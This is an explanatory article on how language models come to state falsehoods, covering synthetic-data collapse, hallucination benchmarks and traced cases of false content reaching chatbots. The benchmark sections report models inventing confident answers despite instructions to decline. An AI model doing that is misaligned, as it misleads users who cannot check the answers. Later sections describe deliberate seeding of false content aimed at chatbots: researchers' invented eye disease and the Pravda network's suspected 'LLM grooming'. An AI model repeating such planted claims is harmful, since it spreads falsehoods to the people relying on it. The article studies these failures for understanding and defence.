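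More recent work also points to gradual, uneven damage. *SIGMA* (2026) repeatedly trained the same base model on successive batches of synthetic text and found a mild but steady decline over 50 generations. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) examined Llama-3-8B-Instruct's skills on school mathematics problems and found that accumulated synthetic data seemed to strengthen what the model already did well and weaken the skills it barely had, a loss that an average score could hide.

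Keeping real data in the training mix is still the standard remedy for model collapse, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), but it may be incomplete. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a finding that adding large amounts of synthetic data produces a worse model than using real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that some researchers think accumulating synthetic data alongside real data only delays collapse.

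The remedy is also harder to apply where little real text exists. *Position* (2026), a paper about low-resource communities, warns that generated content can easily overwhelm small bodies of real text, particularly for dialects, marginalised viewpoints and languages with little written material.

### Why checked AI text can improve a model

Despite these risks, developers increasingly use synthetic data in post-training. It works best where they have a verifier, a check that does not depend on the training text. For example, a developer can have a model write thousands of programs, run them, and keep only those that pass the tests. Trinh and colleagues did something similar for Olympiad geometry, using a program that checks each solution by formal deduction. Such a check adds information about which answers are right, which the model's output alone lacks.

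In Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, several of the researchers behind the gloomy result worked out how good the check must be. They considered questions with two possible answers. A model gives the wrong answer to a share p of them. A checker then keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones, and a new model trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the new model learns the true rule if

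p < 1/(1 + ψ/φ)

The model learns the opposite of the truth when p, the share of answers that are wrong before the check, is above φ/(φ + ψ). Here φ is the share of right answers that survive the check, and ψ is the share of wrong answers that do. Of all the original answers, (1 − p)φ are right and survive, while pψ are wrong and survive, so the surviving right answers outnumber the wrong ones exactly when p is below the threshold.

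Suppose a model writes 100 answers, 40 right and 60 wrong. A checker that keeps 90 percent of the right answers and 10 percent of the wrong ones leaves 36 right and 6 wrong. Its threshold is 0.9, meaning that right answers outnumber wrong ones after checking as long as fewer than 90 percent of the original answers are wrong. A new model can therefore learn from a source that is usually wrong. A checker that keeps 90 percent of both leaves 36 right and 54 wrong, and its threshold is 0.5, the same as with no checker.

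A checker that has learned the same falsehoods as the model is of little use. A second chatbot that learned from the same two hundred vinegar websites would approve the first chatbot's advice about shingles. If it also rejected correct advice for contradicting those websites, the check would make the training text worse. Even if the second chatbot caught 90 percent of errors across medicine, it could still approve every false claim about vinegar baths.

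Feng and colleagues tested their theory by training a small model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that describe how a grid of figures stretches or shrinks space. Only 20.2 percent of its usual answers were within 1 percent of the correct value. When it generated 50 candidate answers to each problem, it often produced an accurate one but failed to rank it first. The best candidate met the 1 percent standard for 60.4 percent of problems, but the candidate the model ranked highest met it for only 19.2 percent.

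The first model was trained on 200,000 correct examples. New models trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the original. When a perfect checker filtered out the wrong answers, accuracy nearly doubled. With an imperfect checker, the new models still beat the original as long as the checker let through no more than about half of the wrong answers.

The second test used summaries of news articles, which can't be checked exactly. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2 on an eighth of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarise all of the articles. They scored each generated summary by how many words it shared with the human one. Training on the best-scoring eighth of the generated summaries produced a better model than training on all the human summaries.

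The researchers also replaced that score with the judgment of other models. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2 but was no better than chance at choosing which of Llama 2's summaries to keep. Llama 2 did better when it chose from its own summaries, even though it had all the same errors as the model that wrote them. Feng and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 favoured articles that were easy to learn from, and that the wider range of articles gave it new information. Word overlap is also a poor measure of whether a summary is true, so this result doesn't show that a model can remove its own false beliefs.

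Verifying Quill's birthday would require something like a birth register. Generating many dates and selecting among them would not replace it, because a checker without access to the register cannot distinguish the correct date from the other 364.

### Estimating how much of the web is AI-written

How serious these problems become depends partly on how much AI text future models are trained on. In February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this as a thousandth of all the words humanity produces. The figure is old and covers only one company. It also doesn't measure the share of web text written by AI, because much of what a chatbot writes stays in private conversations and a single generated article can appear on many sites.

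To estimate the share directly, researchers can run an AI-text detector on a random sample of pages. The share it flags needs correcting for two kinds of error:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of human-written pages that it flags, and its miss rate is the share of AI-written pages that it fails to flag. If both rates are 10 percent and the detector flags 18 percent of all pages, only 10 percent of the pages are AI-written. If it flags 10 percent of all pages, the flagged pages could all be false alarms.

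Researchers can reasonably estimate a detector's false-alarm rate from pages published before chatbots were common, since people wrote nearly all of them. The miss rate is harder to estimate. Researchers can generate test articles with a known model, but the web also contains text from newer models and AI text that people have edited. Some pages mix human and AI writing, so the estimated share of AI-written pages also depends on how much AI text a page must contain to count. An estimate for newly published articles is also a poor guide to the whole web, which includes decades of older pages.

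Developers who want to clean their training data also find AI-written text difficult to detect. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that earlier studies describe how collapse happens but give no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection of text is contaminated. *Position* (2026) warns that filters may be biased against uncommon uses of language, and could remove authentic rare text while leaving synthetic text in place. Such a filter would speed up the loss of rare text that it was meant to prevent.

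Even a perfect detector would identify only whether a person or an AI wrote a page. Using it to filter training data would keep the vinegar claims that people wrote and remove AI-written pages that are correct.

### Musk's proposal to rewrite the training text

In June 2025 Elon Musk proposed a more ambitious way to clean the data. Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, would rewrite the body of human knowledge, "adding missing information and deleting errors", and xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. The proposal shares the premise of "garbage in, garbage out", but relies on Grok's reasoning to correct the text.

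Deleting errors is the more plausible half of the task. Reasoning can expose a contradiction between two documents, a sum that doesn't add up, or a date that conflicts with the known date of an eclipse. Grok could also apply Feng and colleagues' lesson by running code and checking calculations. But where the only evidence is other text, Grok would judge claims using what it had learned from much the same text. It could mistake a true statement in one document for an error because two hundred others repeat a falsehood that contradicts it.

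Adding missing information is harder. Grok could fill some gaps by combining documents, such as using a memoir and a bridge's opening date to narrow down Quill's birthday. It could fill others by searching archives that were left out of its training text. If neither approach finds the answer, the only honest entry is "unknown", because a made-up date would fill the gap with another AI invention.

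The rewritten text would also replace the sources that might expose such mistakes. If xAI trained only on Grok's version, it would follow the procedure that did worst in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments. Keeping the originals alongside the rewrite would avoid that, but it would keep the errors that Musk wants to delete. As a compromise, xAI could keep every original, mark what Grok changed, and record the evidence for each change so that someone could reverse a bad one.

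In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with articles written by its AI model, Grok. Comparing it with Wikipedia can show where the two disagree, but not which is right. To test whether Grok can add missing knowledge, a researcher would have to trace claims that appear only in Grokipedia to records that no AI wrote.

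## What tests of deployed models show

The training experiments used models that researchers had built or altered for the purpose. Tests of the models people use can show whether more capable ones state fewer confident falsehoods. So far, more capable models give more correct answers and make fewer errors overall, but some of those with the most correct answers rarely respond "I don't know" when they lack the answer.

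### Three ways to count errors

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A second figure is the share it answers wrongly. A third, the hallucination rate, is how often the model gave a false answer instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly.

AA-Omniscience, a test by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, makes it possible to work out all three. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models have no web search or other tools, and their instructions are to answer only if confident, because declining is better than being wrong. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, and "28.0" is wrong.

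If a model gets c answers right, p partly right and i wrong, and declines a questions, then

accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

share answered wrongly = i/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly. A model that always declines to answer scores zero.

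In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, the most accurate model does not have the highest net score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46. Out of 100 questions, it therefore gets 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 10. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which works out at about 59 right, 5 wrong and 36 declined or partly answered.

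Fable gets nine more questions right than Carbon and 17 more wrong. Of the 32 questions Fable doesn't get right, it answers 22 falsely, a hallucination rate of about 69 percent. Someone who can easily check each answer might prefer Fable, but Carbon looks much safer for someone who can't.

The hallucination rate can also mislead, since a very knowledgeable model can have a high rate partly because few questions are left for it to decline. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 20 percent, or 10 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. Its developer then teaches it the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined. It now gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10, so its rate rises to 50 percent even though it states no more falsehoods.

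A model that answers few questions correctly can still have a very low hallucination rate if it usually declines to answer the rest. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1 percent, for a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B. When it didn't give the right answer, it almost always declined or gave a partial one.

### Larger models and popular misconceptions

*TruthfulQA*, a 2021 paper by Lin, Hilton and Evans, found some evidence that larger models were less truthful. It tested models on 817 questions that invite a common misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. People answered 94 percent of them truthfully, while the best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58 percent truthfully. Within most model families, the largest models did worst. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 percent less truthful than a counterpart with 125 million.

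Lin and colleagues proposed that larger models gave more false answers because they learn their training text better, including the false claims that people often repeat. That would make these errors systematic. However, the test counted uninformative answers as truthful, and smaller models gave more of them. The researchers had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which made the test harder for that model, although larger models were also less truthful in other model families.

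Post-training made models more truthful in tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that OpenAI's post-trained models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before post-training but much better after it.

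The human raters probably did not teach these models much about coughing and heart attacks. The pretraining text presumably contained both the myth and pages debunking it, and post-training made the models more likely to repeat the debunking. If so, post-training should also work for other well-known myths. It would help less with a falsehood that nobody has debunked, because the raters might believe it too.

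In April 2025, however, OpenAI reported that its new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, the company's own test of facts about public figures. The table gives OpenAI's percentages, which appear to come from runs without web search.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate as OpenAI reported it |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47 | 16 |
| o3 | 59 | 33 |
| o4-mini | 36 | 48 |

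If OpenAI's figures are shares of all questions, as they seem to be, o1 declined about 37 questions in 100 and o3 only about 8. Of the same 100, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more false ones. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but that explaining why would take more research. For o4-mini, it pointed out that smaller models know less about the world.

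### Knowledge has improved faster than restraint

When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. The best score rose to 33 by April 2026 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) and 44 by September (GPT-6 Astra).

The next table shows the most accurate model at each of these dates, tested without search on the original version of the test. The last two columns for April and September are calculated from the accuracy and net score that Artificial Analysis published, so they may be off by a few points. At launch, Grok 4 tied with GPT-5 on accuracy but had a hallucination rate of 64 percent.

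| Date | Most accurate model | Accuracy | All questions answered wrongly | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 86 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67 | 24 | 73 |

In ten months, the share of questions that the most accurate model available answered wrongly fell by half, almost entirely because newer models could answer more questions correctly. When they lacked an answer, they were almost as likely as earlier models to make one up, even though they were instructed to decline.

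GPT-6 Astra improved in a different way. It mainly declined more often, or gave a partial answer, where its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have given a false one. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51 percent for Astra at its maximum effort setting, compared with 92 percent for Sol. Astra's accuracy was only four points higher. It was probably no more than 65 percent, the score of the third most accurate entry in September, because Astra was not in the top three. If so, Astra gave at least 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Sol, and its extra right answers can account for at most four of those.

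The rate rose from 81 percent for GPT-5 to 86 for GPT-5.5 and 92 for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to 51 for Astra. A change in how OpenAI trained the model to deal with uncertainty seems a more likely explanation for this pattern than a steady effect of growing capability, though the score doesn't show what the company changed.

Other comparisons suggest that a model's tendency to guess is partly separate from its general ability. Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53 in September on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines tests of several kinds of work. But Fable's hallucination rate was about 73 percent on the same version of AA-Omniscience, compared with Astra's 51. When AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an older model that ranked below the leaders on many other tests, had a better net score than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking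 and Grok 4 Fast.

Scores from the benchmark's current version, 1.1, aren't directly comparable with those from the original. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Models still can't use search.

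On version 1.1, Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 at maximum effort. Its accuracy can't be above about 66 percent, the third-highest accuracy on the list, so it answers at most 18 in 100 questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, but its net score isn't among the top three, so its accuracy must be about 48 percent or less. It gives roughly two to four false answers per 100 questions and leaves at least half without a fully correct answer.

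These results are evidence against the idea that a capable model must bluff when it lacks knowledge. Argon still bluffs occasionally, even though the test instructions encourage it to decline. People usually don't include such an instruction when they ask a question, so the figures may understate how often it bluffs in ordinary use. They may also overstate it, because most questions people ask chatbots are less specialised than the ones in the test. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, such as one about the heating value of coal coke, and used leading models to make sure they were difficult.

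Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain the scores. Artificial Analysis found that net scores on public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models. Grading by AI adds some uncertainty, with a version of Gemini having graded the original test and GPT-5.6 Luna grading the current one.

The scores also don't isolate the effect of intelligence, because a newer model may have trained on more text, on better text, or for longer, as well as being better at reasoning. The rise in accuracy from 39 to 67 percent shows that developers can greatly reduce the number of false answers, but not that a smarter model with the same training text would have made the same gain.

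### Longer conversations and web search

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA test, which uses short questions that are easy to grade. The paper left open whether models that improve on short questions also become more accurate in longer answers. A model that writes six paragraphs about a court case makes many claims, and it can decline to answer one question but invent details in its answer to another.

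Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems built HalluHard, which tests longer answers. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, they wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A separate model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation.

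Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and about 30 percent with it, the best result in the study. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate fell from 53.8 percent to 38.2 percent with search. Both models date from late 2025, so the current leading models may do better.

Larger models in each family hallucinated less often. Without search, GPT-5-nano hallucinated in 85.1 percent of cases and the full-sized GPT-5 in 71.8 percent. The rates for Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus were 79.5, 65.6 and 60 percent. Comparing models within a family is perhaps a fairer test of capability than comparing models a year apart, because a company's models from the same period may share much of their training text. But the companies don't publish that text, and a larger model can store more of it, so the comparison still can't separate better recall from better judgment.

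More reasoning generally reduced hallucination, but its effects were less consistent. Models that reasoned for longer also wrote longer, more detailed answers, which gave them more chances to be wrong. DeepSeek Reasoner did no better than DeepSeek Chat.

The researchers also checked separately whether a cited source existed and whether it supported the claim. For Opus 4.5 on research questions, search reduced failures on the first check from 38.6 to 7 percent. Failures on the second fell from 83.9 to 29.5 percent, so they remained common even with search. A model can find a real paper and still attribute an invented result to it. This is harder for readers to catch than an invented title, because the link works and they have to open the paper to notice the problem.

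### How often a fact occurs in training data

None of these tests measures how often the answers occurred in the training text. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) measured this for models with public training data in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and the answer. For a question about where Edda Quill was born, they would count only documents that named both Quill and her birthplace.

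Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant documents. For BLOOM, an openly developed model with 176 billion parameters, it went from about 25 percent on questions with ten relevant documents to more than 55 percent on those with ten thousand. Larger models were more accurate with the same number of relevant documents, but the researchers estimated that a model would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to answer questions about rare facts well.

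The correlation between a fact's rarity and models' errors could arise because rare facts are also harder in some other way. To check, Kandpal and colleagues removed documents relevant to certain questions from a training set, trained a new model on the rest, and found that it answered those questions less accurately. Nadkarni and colleagues later confirmed this with OLMo, a more recent open model.

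Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page as a rough measure of its popularity. They found that larger models had improved mainly on popular facts and barely on obscure ones, where looking up documents helped much more. That pattern may have weakened since. AA-Omniscience tests specialist facts that few pages are likely to mention, and the best accuracy on it rose by 28 points between November 2025 and September 2026. Only the developers know whether this came from larger models, better training text or repeated training on specialist documents.

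The studies of frequency also measure whether answers are right or wrong, but not whether models decline to answer. A model could express uncertainty about a fact that appeared once in its training data.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Post-training examples could teach a model to make things up if they contain facts it never learned. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to answer questions concisely by showing it thousands of examples, one of which gives Quill's birthday as 9 May. The model has no earlier evidence for that date. Besides learning the date, it could learn to give a date when asked for the birthday of someone it doesn't know.

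Gekhman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first questioned Google's PaLM 2-M repeatedly and sorted facts by how often it answered correctly. They then trained copies of the model on short questions and answers, varying the share of facts that the original had never answered correctly.

The copies learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As they learned the unknown facts, they got worse at questions about other facts, including ones the original model had known. Their accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples they had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, because by then a copy had learned few of the unknown examples. Removing the unknown examples from the training set also helped.

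Adding correct facts late in training can therefore increase the number of false answers. The experiment used one model and one kind of question, and it measured lost accuracy rather than a failure to say "I don't know". It also leaves open whether models can learn new facts safely in other ways. Slocum and colleagues taught each of their false facts with thousands of varied documents, while the copies in this experiment saw only questions and answers.

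The result also suggests a risk in the obvious remedy for data gaps, which is to add the missing facts. Adding a few hundred correct birthdays as question-and-answer examples would fill those gaps but might lead the model to invent more birthdays for everyone else.

### Tracing an error to its cause

A commercial chatbot may give a wrong date for a court case for several reasons. Its training text may not have contained the date, or may have included a legal blog that printed the wrong one. The text may also have given the right date too few times for the model to learn it reliably, and the model answered anyway. An outsider sees the same wrong date in each case, and the company doesn't publish the training text that would help identify the cause.

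Some tests can help narrow down why a model gave a wrong answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes Google's set of factuality tests, including FACTS Parametric, which can be run without web search. Every answer in that test is supported by Wikipedia, which most language models probably trained on, so a wrong answer is less likely to come from a fact that was missing from the training data altogether. The fact may still have appeared too rarely for the model to learn it, or other websites may have contradicted Wikipedia. The questions are also harder than average, because the test's makers kept the ones that remained difficult for models.

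Errors on very easy questions suggest a cause other than missing data. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam measures how consistently models get easy questions right. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4 percent. If a chatbot usually gets a sum right but sometimes gets the same sum wrong, it clearly has what it needs to work out the answer, so the failures must come from how it produces each answer.

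A test's reference answers can also be wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), also meant for use without search, reduced SimpleQA to a cleaner set of 1,000 questions, partly because some of the original reference answers were false. A model that correctly answered a question with a false reference answer would have lost a point, and the developer might have counted the model's answer as a hallucination.

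Asking a model the same question several times can help show whether it is guessing or repeating a false claim from its training text. Guesses tend to vary, as DeepSeek-V3's did for Kalai's birthday. But a model can also repeat a guess, for example because it strongly favours certain dates, and a false claim with little support in the training text may appear in only some of its answers. The most direct check would be to search the training text for the wrong answer, remove the documents that contain it and retrain the model. Outsiders can do this with OLMo, but only the developers could do it with GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon.

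## Documented cases of false content reaching AI answers

Some falsehoods are so unusual that outsiders can trace their source without seeing a company's training text. Bixonimania, for example, is an invented disease whose name did not exist before March 2024. If a chatbot says that blue light causes it, that claim must have originated with the people who invented the disease.

### An invented eye condition

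Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, led a team that made up a condition in which too much screen light supposedly causes sore eyes and discoloured eyelids. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalls that few of her students, or even of people working in AI, understood how developers build language models. She wanted a case she could follow from a loose mention on the web to a chatbot's diagnosis. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two posts about the condition on the blogging site Medium and two papers on a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review.

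The team made the fraud easy to spot. Hindustan Times' *The fake disease that fooled AI* reports that Osmanovic Thunström chose the name because "mania" is a psychiatric term that would not appear in the name of a real eye condition. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates roughly as "lying loser". The second paper, *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024), describes a trial on "fifty made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation, "for its work in advanced trickery". Other clues take a little more knowledge to notice. The paper gives the wavelength of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is mostly green, yellow and red. It also sorts patients into skin types such as Q and Z, although the scale runs from I to VI.

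Chatbots described the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light and recommended seeing an ophthalmologist. Perplexity, a search engine that writes its own answers, gave a prevalence of one in 90,000. The second preprint contains no such figure, so Perplexity either found it in another text or made it up. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted the disease. Chris Stokel-Walker reported these answers in *Nature* in April 2026.

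The chatbots' answers depended on how the question was worded. Smithsonian magazine points out that some of the answers came from questions that already contained the word "bixonimania". When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours in front of a screen. Someone who asked about itchy eyes was therefore unlikely to get the false diagnosis straight away, but someone who had come across the name and wanted to check it could get a confident confirmation.

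### Whether training or retrieval carried it

When Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment, she expected the planted texts to enter Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. But the dates suggest that the first false answers came from retrieval rather than training.

Copilot gave its answer about bixonimania on 13 April 2024, according to *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026) in the Greek newspaper Το Βήμα. The first preprint appeared on 26 April, as Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports, and the second on 6 May. Copilot therefore can't have learned about the disease from these fake studies, although some accounts, including Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, say chatbots picked it up within weeks of their appearance.

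That leaves the blog posts as a possible source, and they were at most about a month old. Developers usually need months to turn newly collected text into a finished model, but Copilot could search the web while answering. Copilot may instead have had no information about bixonimania and guessed, since "relatively rare condition" would suit almost any unfamiliar medical name. Gemini's mention of blue light is harder to explain as a guess, unless blue light was in the question.

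A search for the name would have found little except the team's own texts, so the false claim had no competing accounts, as a wrong birthday for Einstein would. Once the preprints were online, their format may also have made chatbots more likely to repeat the claim. Το Βήμα reports that, according to Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, language models are more likely to elaborate on false information if it looks like a medical paper than if it looks like a social media post. Slocum and colleagues found that realistic presentation made little difference when they trained models on false documents, so a professional appearance may matter more for text that a chatbot looks up than for text in its training data.

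Training could have played a part later, because the second preprint stayed online for nearly two years. By then the disease had also appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Cureus*. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India and found that those with more severe discolouration spent more time looking at screens. In discussing this result, they called bixonimania "an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" (POM is the medical term for the dark circles) and cited the second preprint.

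Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made language models treat the disease as more credible. That is plausible, but she describes no comparison of answers from before and after the paper came out. A program that counts agreeing sources could mistake the *Cureus* paper for independent confirmation, although its sentence about bixonimania relies entirely on the fake preprint.

### How the correction happened

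*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, only after *Nature* contacted the journal. Tangermann quotes the retraction notice, which mentions "three irrelevant references, including one reference to a fictitious disease". The editors also no longer trusted the work's accuracy or origin, according to Hindustan Times. The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' paper on 10 April, three days after *Nature* published its report.

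In March 2026, ChatGPT was still inconsistent about bixonimania. It told *Nature* that the term was "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", and a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI replied that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information, which doesn't explain why the answer changed. ChatGPT may have searched the web one time and relied on what it had learned in training the other, or it may have had low confidence both times and given different answers by chance. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* reports that Google attributed Gemini's earlier answers to older models.

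After *Nature*'s report, Straight Arrow News asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about dark circles and sore, itchy eyes. None suggested bixonimania, and all three said it wasn't real when asked directly. When a Hindustan Times columnist tried ChatGPT about a month after the report, it did not recognise the term and suggested that it might be a typo or a joke. ChatGPT was probably answering from recall, because a search should have turned up the *Nature* article. If so, it responded appropriately to a gap in its training data.

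These later answers are weak evidence that chatbots have become better at spotting fake research. The web now contains prominent articles explaining that bixonimania is a hoax, so a chatbot only has to find one. A fairer test would use a newly invented disease that no journalist has exposed.

### A scanning error that models memorised

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," which is not a scientific method, is clearer evidence that training can pass on an error. Aaron Snoswell, Kevin Witzenberger and Rayane El Masri of Queensland University of Technology described its origin in The Conversation in April 2025. Two papers from the 1950s were printed in columns, and when they were scanned decades later, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next.

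The phrase later appeared in about 22 scientific papers. In some of them, it probably came from a second error, since the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Some authors may also have picked up the phrase from AI writing tools.

To find out which models had learned the phrase, the Queensland researchers gave them extracts from the original papers and let them continue the text. The older models GPT-2 and BERT did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 consistently did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also reproduced the error. The researchers concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source.

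This is good evidence of memorisation, because the models completed the text without looking anything up, but weaker evidence that a chatbot would recommend the technique to a biologist. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting a page as it appears in the data, including any scanning errors.

Springer Nature retracted one paper containing the phrase, while Elsevier first defended the phrase in another and then issued a correction. Neither step changes a model that has already learned the phrase. A developer could delete every page containing it before training the next model, but that would also delete the articles explaining that the phrase is nonsense.

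### An update that Google never released

Many marketers' websites publish articles about each change to Google's search rankings. Some of those articles described a September 2025 "Perspective" core update, a broad change to the rankings that never happened. Google released core updates in March, June and December of that year.

In *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray, a search-marketing consultant, describes asking Perplexity for recent news about search. Its answer presented the "Perspective" update as fact, citing articles on marketing agencies' websites that appeared to be AI-written. Because Perplexity linked to these articles, retrieval is the obvious explanation for its answer.

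This resembles the AI-written biography that supplied Edda Quill's birthday, except that here other automated sites may have copied the invention. If so, a search tool would find several pages that seemed to agree. The name may have come from Google's real Perspectives feature, which would have made the invention more convincing.

This claim is much easier to check than Quill's birthday, because Google lists its ranking updates on a public status page. Perplexity repeated the claim when it could have compared the articles with that list, so the error came more from how it chose its sources than from a lack of evidence.

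### Retracted papers

When a discredited study is retracted, the notice usually appears on the publisher's website, while copies of the paper elsewhere remain unchanged. A model may learn the paper's claims from those copies, from news coverage or from other papers that cite it, without connecting them to the notice.

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025), Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 papers, 30 times each. All the papers had attracted a lot of attention online, and journals had retracted them or flagged them for serious problems. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or the relevant errors, and 190 of the papers received fairly high scores.

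The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. It gave a positive answer about two thirds of the time. The model had no web search, so its answers came from its training. However, a retracted paper can contain true statements, and some of these claims may have had support elsewhere. The stronger result is therefore that none of the thousands of quality reports mentioned a retraction.

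Tools that search the scientific literature have the same problem, but their developers can fix it more easily. In 2025, MIT Technology Review asked several of them questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, all without noting the retractions. Consensus then added better retraction data, and in a repeat of the test that August, it cited only 5. Its developers only had to change what the search returned, not retrain a language model.

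### The Pravda network

Most of these falsehoods reached chatbots without anyone trying to deceive the public, but the Pravda network is a more deliberate operation. Researchers disagree about how well it works on AI. The network consists of about 150 websites in dozens of languages that republish pro-Russian claims, and it has no connection to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites attract few human readers, so the group suggested that they may be aimed at AI companies' crawlers, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

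NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, tested ten chatbots and published the results in March 2025. It took 15 false claims that the network had spread and presented each in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the false claim in about 33 percent of answers, debunked it in 48 percent and gave no information in 18 percent.

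Maxim Alyukov and colleagues got a very different result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, which the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review published in August 2025. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok with 13 prompts about Russian claims, ranging from widely reported ones to ones that hardly any outlet had covered. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
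|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each presented in three ways | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers repeating a false claim | 33 percent | 5 percent |
| Answers linking to the Pravda network | 12 percent | 8 percent |

The two audits differ far more on how often chatbots repeated false claims than on how often they linked to Pravda sites. Part of the reason is that chatbots sometimes link to a site without agreeing with it. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, most of the answers that linked to the network debunked its claims or warned that the source was unreliable.

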